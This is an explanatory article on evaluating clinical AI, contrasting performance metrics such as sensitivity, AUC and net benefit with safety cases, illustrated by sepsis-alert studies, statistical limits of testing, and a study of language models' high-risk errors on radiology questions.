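# Performance metrics and safety cases in the evaluation of clinical AI

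## What performance metrics measure and what a safety case is

Clinical AI is software that uses a trained model to help clinicians detect, predict or treat illness. Researchers and developers mostly judge it by performance metrics, numbers that summarise how often a model's outputs match reference answers on a set of test cases. Safety engineers, whose methods come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, also ask for a safety case before a system reaches patients. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined setting. People who work on clinical AI disagree about how much a safety case adds to good measurements.

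Evaluations of clinical AI often rely on performance scores. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a systematic review of 187 studies, found that 94.1% assessed accuracy, while 2.7% assessed whether a model's confidence was warranted. Only 24.1% clearly used data from real patients.

The running example is a sepsis alert. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that gives every hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. An alert appears when the score passes a threshold that the hospital has chosen. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from Epic showing that 731 hospitals were using the second version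 by August 2025. A hospital considering the model needs to know both how often the alert is right and whether it is safe to use on its own wards with its own staff.

### How often is it right?

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the alert on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The model ran silently, so no clinician saw its scores. A stay counted as flagged if the score reached 25, the threshold that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. The resulting counts form a confusion matrix, a table that sorts cases by what the model did and what turned out to be true. (The counts for stays without sepsis follow from the published percentages, with some rounding.)

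| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 650 | 3,830 | 4,480 |
| Not flagged | 399 | 27,070 | 27,470 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,900 | 31,950 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the model got right, here about 87%. A model that never raised an alert would score higher, at 97%, because few patients develop sepsis. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags (650 of 1,049, or 62%), and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag (87.6%).

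*Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the condition. At Tufts it was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. It depends heavily on how common the condition is. In a larger study, Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems and set each site's threshold to give 60% sensitivity. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, specificity was 96% and positive predictive value was 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had lower specificity, at 88%, but higher positive predictive value, at 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

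Unlike all these figures, the *AUC*, or area under the ROC curve, does not change when the hospital moves the threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. At Tufts the AUC was 0.86.

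The sepsis model's AUC was 0.86 or 0.62, depending on how Tuttle and colleagues counted cases. For the higher figure, they gave each stay a single score, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never had sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. Clinicians receive new scores throughout a stay, so the researchers also went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. Counted this way, the same model on the same patients had the lower AUC and about 24 false alerts for every true one. Neither AUC is a mistake, but a buyer who reads "AUC 0.86" needs to know whether it was calculated by stay or by hour.

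*Calibration* is how closely a model's probabilities match how often the event happens. Of 100 patients with a stated risk of 10%, about ten should have the condition. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but the new probabilities would steer even a woman at extremely high risk away from the surgery she needs.

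The same paper separates statistical measures like these from measures of clinical utility, which weight each kind of error. Doctors often use a 10% threshold for ADNEX, which amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each one that treats a cancer. *Net benefit* includes this ratio in the score. It divides the false positives by the number one would accept per true positive, subtracts the result from the true positives, and divides the difference by the number of patients. On the Tufts counts, the same model would leave a hospital that accepts nine false alerts per true one ahead by the equivalent of about 224 true alerts, and a hospital that accepts only five behind by about 116. The second hospital would do better with no alert at all.

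### Is it safe to use here?

Net benefit weighs errors by the harm they do, but it is still calculated from the four cells of the table, whereas safety engineers start from the harm. A *hazard* is a situation arising from the use of a system that could lead to patient harm. For example, the sepsis alert may fail to go off while a patient deteriorates, or a nurse may dismiss a true alert after a night of false ones. *Risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The table gives the rate of missed cases, 38%, but the risk also depends on what happens after a case is missed. A doctor may spot the sepsis anyway, in which case the patient is not harmed. On a ward where staff have come to rely on the alert, a missed case could delay treatment by hours.

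When a risk is too high, engineers write a *safety requirement*, a testable condition that the system or a component must meet to make the risk acceptable. Suppose a hospital decides that a warning less than an hour before onset is too late to be useful, and requires a lead time of at least one hour. The median lead time at Tufts was two hours, but a quarter of the flagged sepsis cases had a lead time of 45 minutes or less. The alert would therefore fail the requirement in at least a quarter of the cases it caught.

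*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) takes its definitions of the two main kinds of checking from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a body of national regulators. *Verification* confirms with objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements. *Validation* confirms that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use. If a system is required to give warnings an hour ahead, checking the alert log to see whether it did is verification, and finding out whether an hour gives this hospital's staff enough time to act is part of validation. Both are meant to provide *assurance*, which is justified confidence that the system has a stated property, such as safety, in its intended use.

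It matters whether "the system" means the model, the product or the clinical service. The model is the trained function that turns a patient's record into a score. The product adds the threshold, the alert on the screen and the rules for muting it. The clinical service also includes the staff, wards, laboratory and routines. Tuttle and colleagues kept the model the same and simulated a common product setting that mutes further alerts for eight hours after each one. The hour-by-hour AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Their likely explanation is that early false alerts suppressed later ones that would have mattered.

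The hospital service in which a model is used can do as much damage as the model itself. Epic advises against relying on its sepsis model's first-hour scores for patients who have no blood count result yet. The number of septic patients in this group depends partly on how quickly a hospital draws blood and runs the test. Across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the group made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of encounters with sepsis, and the study's AUC figures exclude those patients.

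Regulators have independently reached a similar view. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use differ. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, go further and argue that when a clinician makes the final decision on an AI recommendation, nobody can assure the software in isolation, because the clinician is part of the system. A clinician who accepts the tool's advice blindly is no safeguard, but one who works out the answer independently each time gets little from the tool.

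### What a safety case contains

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on autonomous systems for the British defence laboratory Dstl, describe three parts of a safety case. A *claim* asserts something about the system or a part of it. *Evidence* is the factual material the case rests on, such as test results. The *argument* is the reasoning that justifies the claim from the evidence. A top claim like "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test directly, so the writer keeps breaking it into sub-claims until each is precise enough for evidence to support or refute.

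Many engineers draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Its rules are in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains. A *goal* is a claim, drawn as a rectangle. A *strategy*, drawn as a parallelogram, describes how a goal follows from the goals beneath it. *Context* records the setting in which a claim or strategy holds, and a *solution*, drawn as a circle, is a reference to a piece of evidence. A very small and invented argument for the sepsis alert might run like this:

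- Goal 1: The sepsis alert is acceptably safe for adult inpatients at Hospital A.
- Context, attached to Goal 1: software version 2, threshold 25, current staffing and laboratory times.
- Strategy: argue over each identified hazard in turn.
- Goal 2: The risk from missed and late alerts is acceptable.
- Solution: report of the silent trial at Hospital A.

The example has five boxes but only four kinds of element, because a strategy cannot lead straight to evidence in this notation. The writer has to state the claim that the evidence is meant to support, so a reader can check whether it does. A silent trial only partly supports Goal 2, for example, since nobody acted on the alerts. A full case would also have a branch for every other hazard.

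*Defeater* is the engineering term for a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. One defeater in the sepsis studies is that both counted a patient as septic only if someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics. The 62% sensitivity therefore leaves out patients whose sepsis every clinician overlooked, for whom an alert might matter most.

Habli and colleagues think a safety case is valuable mainly because writing the argument down exposes hidden assumptions, which others can then challenge. SCSC openly acknowledges that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

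### The thesis and its rival

Jia and colleagues state the central claim in the dispute carefully. They write that performance, measured by error rates or AUC, is "necessary but not sufficient to assure safety of ML" (machine learning). Their example is a neural network that predicts when an intensive care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. In their safety argument, they use its AUC of 0.923 as evidence that it performs well and beats simpler models. Other branches of the argument, several of them unfinished, concern data quality, software correctness and whether the predictions rest on clinically sensible factors. They add that the evidence does not justify using the network on patients, and that such systems will often need clinical trials as well.

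The rival view is that good metrics and clinical trials are enough. Its defenders can accept that a high AUC is not sufficient. Van Calster and colleagues say that good discrimination and calibration do not justify concluding that a model should guide surgery, and they recommend reporting calibration plots and net benefit alongside the AUC. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can keep strong discrimination or good calibration after deployment and still leave patients worse off. They conclude that evaluators should look at the model's effect on treatment decisions and outcomes. The obvious way to do that is a trial that compares patients treated with and without the model. Wong and colleagues' study of the sepsis alert was large, but it was not designed to measure any effect on mortality.

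A reader can reasonably ask what a safety case adds to a trial. A trial measures what happens to patients, including harms from hazards that no engineer thought to list, while a safety case covers only the hazards its authors foresaw. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that most are static documents, which go out of date as the model or clinical setting changes.

The two camps are closer than they look, since a trial report can serve as evidence (a "solution") in a GSN diagram, and is probably the best evidence available. Even if metrics are insufficient, a written argument may not supply what is missing. To do so, it must either reveal hazards that the metrics and trials would have missed or give a hospital sound reasons to believe that a result from elsewhere will hold on its own wards.

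## Logical and statistical limits of test scores as proof of safety

A test score records how a model did on one set of past cases. Whether the risk to future patients is acceptable is another matter, and anyone who wants to get from the score to that conclusion needs at least six further premises:

- The test cases are representative of the patients the model will meet, both in kind and in proportion.
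- The reference answers, or labels, are right.
- The score counts errors according to the harm they do.
- The hospital will use the model at the tested threshold and in the tested workflow.
- Staff will catch as many of the model's errors as the hospital is counting on.
- Patients, equipment, staff and software will stay much as they were during the test.

All six may be true of a given hospital, but the score is not evidence for any of them. The studies of the sepsis alert already showed some failures. The labels left out sepsis that nobody noticed, and a muting rule cut the hour-by-hour AUC almost to chance.

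### From a score to a risk

In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) defines acceptable safety with a formula that weights each input a system could meet in its intended setting by its probability of occurring there. The system is acceptably safe if the inputs it handles within agreed bounds make up a large enough share of the total weight. A test estimates this share by counting cases, which works only if each kind of case appears in the test about as often as it will in use. Burton is writing about automated driving, where nobody can fully know these probabilities, and concludes that measured failure rates will typically not be enough on their own. A hospital is better placed than a car maker to estimate these probabilities because it keeps records of the patients it treats.

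In Burton's account, an error by the model becomes a safety-related failure only if later steps do not make up for it, and in a hospital the later steps are mostly people. One can therefore write the expected harm per patient as a sum over hazards:

expected harm = Σ (*f* × *e* × *u* × *s*)

Here is what the four factors mean for one hazard, a missed case of sepsis, with the Tufts figures where they exist.

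| Factor | Meaning | Missed sepsis at Tufts |
|---|---|---|
| *f*, frequency | How often a patient has sepsis | 3.3% of stays |
| *e*, error | How often the alert misses it | 38% |
| *u*, uncaught | How often nobody else notices in time | Unknown |
| *s*, severity | How much harm the delay does | Unknown |

A performance metric estimates *e*, the probability of error. For missed cases, this is one minus sensitivity, and for false alarms, it is one minus specificity. Positive predictive value also depends on *f*, and accuracy combines the error rates of all the hazards into one figure. None of these metrics includes *u* or *s*.

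The factors a metric leaves out can matter as much as the one it measures. At Tufts, the alert had a sensitivity of 62% and missed 399 septic patients. If doctors would have noticed nine in ten of those patients in time anyway, about 40 would be treated late, compared with about 200 if doctors would have noticed only half. The alert's sensitivity is the same in both cases. To reduce the number treated late from 200 to 40 by improving the model alone, the vendor would have to raise sensitivity to 92%.

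The formula is a simplification, because its factors affect one another. A model that raises more false alarms may also make staff slower to act on the true ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observed that the risk from any alarm system depends on its rates of false and missed alarms together with its interface and its operators' training. They added that when a new alarm replaces an old one, the risk is easy to assess only if the two behave almost identically.

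### What a good average can hide

If a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have the disease, it will flag 90 of the 100 who have it and 990 of the 9,900 who do not. Its positive predictive value is 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%. At a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same model's positive predictive value is 69%. Adding extra positive cases to a test set is sensible when a disease is rare, but a developer who does so will see something like 69%, while the hospital will get 8.3%. The hospital's nurses will also have to handle eleven false alarms for every true one, which is likely to affect how many true ones they act on.

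Accuracy has a different weakness. Suppose two models each make 50 errors on the same 1,000 scans, of which 50 show an urgent condition. Model A finds every urgent case and refers 50 patients who did not need it. Model B misses 10 of the urgent cases and refers 40 patients unnecessarily. Both models are 95% accurate, but Model A costs 50 people an extra appointment, while Model B sends home ten people who needed urgent treatment. (Researchers have measured gaps of this kind in real models, as the next section describes.)

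Sensitivity distinguishes these two models (100% against 80%), but it is still an average. For example, a test might include 2,000 patients with a disease, 100 of whom have an implant that distorts the scan. If a model detects the disease in 95% of patients without the implant and 60% of those with it, it detects 1,865 cases, an overall sensitivity of 93%. Yet it is eight times as likely to miss the disease in a patient with the implant. This difference would be hard to see in a smaller test, even for someone looking for it. With 200 positive cases and the same share of implants, only ten cases would come from patients with the implant, and a result of six out of ten is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

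A defender of metrics can fairly argue that reporting another metric would fix each of these problems: predictive value at the local prevalence, sensitivity alongside accuracy, or results by subgroup. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a systematic way to do this. Testers sort their cases into classes, measure the error rate in each class, and reweight the results by how often each class occurs in use. If patients with the implant made up 20% of positive cases at a hospital, reweighting would lower the expected sensitivity from 93% to 88%. *CUBICS* (2026) likewise estimates a separate failure rate for each situation, on the ground that a single overall rate makes poor use of scarce evidence when failures are rare.

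Even so, someone has to decide beforehand which classes matter, because no one can reweight a class that has no cases in the test. Choosing the classes is hazard analysis, since it requires knowing how the model could fail and whom it could hurt.

### Proving that a dangerous error is rare

Some errors do so much harm that even a low rate is too high, and here the obstacle is the number of test cases. Suppose a model makes no dangerous error in *n* independent cases. Its true rate of dangerous errors, *p*, may still be above zero, because a model with rate *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of getting through *n* cases cleanly. The tester asks how high *p* could be before such a clean run became surprising, and by convention "surprising" means a probability of 5%:

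(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand clean cases put the rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean cases. If one dangerous error occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 cases.

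Only cases in which the error could have happened count towards the total. A model cannot miss a cancer in a patient who has none, so a test that requires 30,000 error-free cases requires 30,000 patients with cancer. If 1% of the people screened have the disease, the testers need to screen three million people to find them.

"95% confidence" is also easy to misread. It means that if the true rate were worse than the bound, a clean run of this length would have at most a 5% chance, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that the model has a 95% probability of meeting the bound. The calculation also assumes independent cases, so ten scans of one patient cannot count as ten cases. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*,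 point to earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected the result.

Aircraft software engineers encountered these limits decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every ten billion hours. Testers running a single copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

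Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. For an even chance of a billion further failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion failure-free hours. Even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so a requirement this strict is not absurd. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes aviation's one-in-a-billion figure as a target for the assurance argument rather than a measured failure rate.

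In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating their actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 deaths. Waymo's driverless taxis have since driven roughly 275 million miles, though mostly after entering service.

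This problem applies only partly to medicine, because hospitals rarely need such extreme rates. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles of test driving would be enough to assess the rates of injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of surgery, which is so prone to failure when humans do it that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. If a hospital's radiologists miss one urgent finding in 50, about 150 urgent scans without a miss would show, by the rule of three, that a model does no worse.

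Computing time is seldom a problem either. Butler and Finelli were generally pessimistic, but they made an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing to reach their one-in-a-billion standard. A model that reads one photograph per patient is similar. At the same speed, a computer could test it on 30,000 stored photographs in under an hour.

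Even a large enough test set is limited by the accuracy of its labels. Butler and Finelli warned that checking an answer can take much longer than producing it. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that simulation had made very long tests feasible, and that the main doubt had become whether one could trust the test's own answers. Suppose specialists mislabel one case in 1,000. A test set of 30,000 then contains about 30 wrong labels, while a model right at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would make only three dangerous errors. Adding more cases would not enable such a test to establish the bound. The limit on what anyone can prove depends on the system, the kind of evidence and how much testing someone will pay for. Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical ceiling.

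### What prior evidence can add

Before testing a system, assessors know something about how its makers built it. Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge. They first state a probability that the system meets some goal, and then update it on the test results. Zhao and colleagues use a cautious version, in which assessors state only the beliefs that the evidence supports and the method uses the worst case for everything else.

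Say the assessor has confidence *θ* that the error rate is no higher than a design goal *ε*, and wants to be 95% sure that it is below a looser bound *p*. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the rate is exactly *ε* if the developers met the goal and just above *p* if they did not. Each clean case slightly favours the first possibility. After *n* clean cases, the odds that the system meets the bound are approximately

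*θ*/(1 − *θ*) × e^((*p* − *ε*)*n*)

Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence already has odds of 9 to 1, so the test only has to slightly more than double them. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, the odds are 1 to 9, and the test has to multiply them by 171.

For driverless cars with a design goal 100 times better than human drivers, Zhao and colleagues calculate that assessors need 69 million death-free miles if they start out 90% confident that the goal is met, and 476 million if they start out 10% confident. Kalra and Paddock's figure is 275 million. For a clinical model with a failure-rate bound of 1 in 10,000 and a design goal of one in a million, the same calculation gives about 7,500 or 52,000 failure-free cases, compared with 30,000 from the rule of three. Confidence has a different meaning in the two methods, so the comparison is rough,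 but strong prior evidence can cut the testing by three quarters, while weak prior evidence does not reduce it. No amount of failure-free testing will support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the assessor began with no grounds for one.

The source of the 90% therefore matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A sepsis alert has no such backup apart from the staff. A developer's track record is another possible source, but Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that it provides little confidence. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no other knowledge should estimate the chance of success next time as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe products, the probability that the eleventh is safe is 92%, but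 only if all eleven are alike and the first ten really were safe.

Good engineering practice is even harder to convert into a number. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, still did not agree on what following it showed about a system's dependability. This is awkward for advocates of safety cases, because a written argument is the natural place to set out prior evidence but cannot make that evidence stronger.

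Test evidence becomes weaker when a system is changed or used somewhere new. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to support the safety claim there, and a company that wants to use it in another city. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the car needs no more testing. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, well over twice what the first city required. The requirement rises because the assessor's strong belief about the design goal applied to the first city, and for the second the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse. The same mathematics applies to a new software version. On these cautious assumptions, a hospital that is 80% sure it resembles the test site would in effect have to repeat the testing.

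Littlewood and Strigini report that some colleagues they respect reject such calculations, because they think putting probabilities on design faults is infeasible and invites self-delusion. They reply that a dispute over which engineering practices work better is already a dispute about how often the resulting systems will fail. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a safety engineers' mailing list by a researcher who worked on the Bayesian analysis of cars, concedes that the assumption of an unchanging world is normally wrong. The post defends the calculations as a best case, since a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic. This use is modest but practical, since a hospital can apply the rule of three to a vendor's brochure in a minute.

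### Whether better metrics close the gap

Net benefit, unlike accuracy, already weights the two kinds of error differently. If *t* is the probability of disease at which a doctor would just be willing to act, the formula is:

net benefit = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and *N* is the number of patients. At the threshold probability *t*, the doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating, so the expected gain from treating a sick patient, *t* × gain, equals the expected loss from treating a healthy one, (1 − *t*) × loss. The loss is therefore *t*/(1 − *t*) times the gain, which gives the weight.

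Cost-weighted error is the sum of the false negatives and the weighted false positives, divided by *N*. Every patient with the disease is either a true positive or a false negative, so net benefit equals the prevalence minus the cost-weighted error, and the two measures always rank models tested on the same patients in the same order. Both distinguish between the two models that were 95% accurate. At a threshold of 5%, where a miss counts as 19 times as bad as a needless referral, Model A has a net benefit equivalent to 47 true positives per 1,000 scans and Model B has 38.

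Fixing the threshold also avoids a problem with the area under a curve, which averages over settings that no hospital would choose. In *Investigating the Failure Modes of the AUC metric*, Mishra, Arunkumar and Baral (2022) studied a curve that plots a model's accuracy against the share of questions it answers when it may decline the rest, rather than the ROC curve. On one set of film reviews, the language model BERT-base had a larger area under this curve than the bigger BERT-large. But BERT-large was more accurate on the answers that the models gave with most confidence, which are the only ones that a user who can tolerate few errors would rely on.

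Net benefit therefore deals with much of the objection about harm, but it gives every missed case the same weight. A missed slow-growing tumour and a missed ruptured artery each count as one false negative, so a model could raise its net benefit by finding more of the tumours while missing more of the ruptured arteries. An analyst can give each hazard its own weight, but must then identify the hazards and justify the weights using information that no test set contains. Net benefit also treats every true positive as if staff acted on the alert and every miss as if nobody caught it.

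Rare disasters also remain a problem because they barely change an average score. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* criticizes standard evaluations in general for this and recommends tests that search for extreme failures. It also proposes treating any non-zero rate of catastrophic failure as unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. This standard is hard to apply in medicine, where few treatments would meet it and leaving patients untreated can also be catastrophic. The paper's more useful principle is that safety claims should require stronger evidence as the possible harm becomes more severe.

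### Working back from the hazard to the metric

One can start with an acceptable rate of harm and work out what score the model needs, rather than compute a score and then ask whether it is good enough. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a restricted area. The system uses a neural network to look for no-entry signs in camera images.

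Pai takes the starting point from an earlier safety assessment, which classed a failure of the warning as minor. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure about once in 1,000 flight hours. Engineers divide this allowance among the parts of the system, and the network's share comes to two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The network gets 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. The system therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If each image is an independent trial with miss probability *m*, the probability of failure is

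Σ C(12, *k*) × *m*ᵏ × (1 − *m*)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. The result meets the target as long as *m* is below about 12.4%. Pai rounds this down to 10%, so the network needs a sensitivity of at least 90% per image. To check that the true error rate is close enough to the measured one, Pai then calculates that the testers need about 26,400 independent samples.

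A sensitivity of 90% is enough here, although it sounds low for a safety system, because at that level the formula gives a failure in about one of every 20,000 operations. The derivation gives engineers a reason for the number, which a developer who simply reports the highest score they could reach does not have. It also fills a gap that Pai notes in earlier assurance cases, which made the link between metrics and system safety a key goal but did not explain how to establish it.

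But the low failure rate depends almost entirely on assuming independence, and successive images from a moving camera are not independent. Fog that hides a sign in one frame probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network misses either all 12 images or none, the system fails in 10% of operations, about 2,000 times as often. Pai acknowledges that the assumption does not hold, uses it only to set the requirement, and says that testers must verify the system on realistic sequences. A hospital deriving a target for the sepsis alert would face the same problem. A septic patient whose readings look ordinary at 2:00 will probably look ordinary at 2:15, so scoring the patient every 15 minutes does not give the alert a series of independent chances to detect sepsis.

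Pai also assumes that the camera works, that nothing else at the airport resembles a no-entry sign, and that the mix of inputs stays stable over the period for which the target applies. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic. The derivation starts by classing a missed sign as a minor failure, largely because pilots look out for the signs themselves and the system is only a backup. If pilots came to rely on the warning, a missed sign would no longer be minor, the allowance would shrink, and a sensitivity of 90% might no longer be enough, even though the network and its test results had not changed.

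## Tests of models on datasets and question sets

In the earlier calculation, two models were equally accurate but one was far more dangerous. To find out whether real models differ in this way, researchers have to decide how harmful each possible mistake is before they run the test, and most have not done so. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 studies of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Of these studies, 143 measured accuracy, 23 measured control of harmful information, two measured privacy and none measured security. These counts are rough because the reviewers sorted measures by keyword and, for example, put "concise" under fairness. Their search ended in January 2025, and several groups have since published tests that score harm directly.

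### Two hundred radiology questions

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 LLMs on the same 200 text-only, multiple-choice radiology questions. Beforehand, a radiologist reviewed all 865 answer options and labelled a third of them "high-risk" because acting on them could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. A model makes a high-risk error when it picks a wrong answer with this label.

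The researchers also put each question to a model repeatedly, to see how stable its answer was. They called an error dangerously overconfident if the chosen option was risky and the model's stability score was at least 0.80 out of 1. (Stability is a stand-in for confidence here. It is not a calibrated probability of being right.)

Each of the 34 models answered the questions under six conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model gets only the question. Clean evidence adds a short explanation by a radiologist who knew the answer, and conflict evidence adds one distracting sentence to that explanation. In standard retrieval, the model gets passages from a single search of Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. In agentic retrieval, software searches and reasons in several steps, then writes a report for the model. The last condition fills the model's input to its limit with retrieved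 passages. The table gives averages over all the models, and its last column can be derived from the first two.

| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence | High-risk share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |
| Conflict evidence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 47% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
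| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |
| Maximum context | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 41% |

Accuracy and safety diverge most clearly in the comparison between the two kinds of retrieval. A hospital choosing on accuracy would pick the agentic system, and would get slightly more high-risk errors and noticeably more dangerous overconfidence. The difference in high-risk errors is only 0.7 percentage points, or between one and two questions per model. The difference in overconfidence is larger, plausibly because the agent's report stayed the same each time, so a misleading report would push a model towards the same wrong answer on every attempt. The agentic system did better on two other labels. Its answers contradicted the clean evidence less often (9.0% against 11.7%), and fewer of them directly supported an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation (1.6% against 1.9%). Which system is safer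 therefore depends on the label used to judge safety.

With clean evidence, all 34 models became more accurate and made fewer high-risk errors, and the average high-risk rate fell by more than three quarters. This counts against any claim that accuracy and safety are unrelated. The last column of the table suggests that high-risk errors mostly rose and fell with errors in general, since they made up between 40% and 47% of errors in every condition. Assuming no correct answer was labeled high-risk, 43% of the wrong options were, so the models' errors were about as likely to be high-risk as wrong options picked at random.

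On this evidence, accuracy is a decent guide to which of two systems is more dangerous when their scores are far apart. Buyers comparing leading products will usually find that the scores are close, which makes accuracy a poor guide for them.

No hospital could provide clean evidence, because preparing it requires someone who already knows the answer. Wind and colleagues attribute 45% of the variation in high-risk errors to the condition and 8% to the model family, and argue that safety depends more on the deployment than on the model. But two of their six conditions came close to giving the answer away, so the 45% is larger than it would be for systems that a hospital could install.

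Average confidence was high even on high-risk errors, so it gave staff little warning of them. In the closed-book condition, it was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. With agentic retrieval, the figures were 96.8% and 93.0%. A hospital that sent only low-confidence answers to a radiologist would miss most of the high-risk errors.

The models also tended to get the same questions wrong. All 34 missed one question, and 33 of them chose a high-risk option. A vote among three models was usually no more accurate than the best of the three alone, and on about 6% of closed-book questions all three picked the same wrong option. A second model is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks, because it tends to fail on the same cases as the first.

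The reliability of the rates depends on the labels, which one radiologist assigned. A second, less experienced radiologist relabelled every option without seeing the first set, and the two agreed on 59.8% of the high-risk labels, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. The second radiologist defined risk more broadly, which explains part of the disagreement, but with labels this inconsistent, a gap of 0.7 points between two retrieval systems is weak evidence of a real difference. The models were also not given any images, although a radiologist's work begins with them.

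### Harm in written advice

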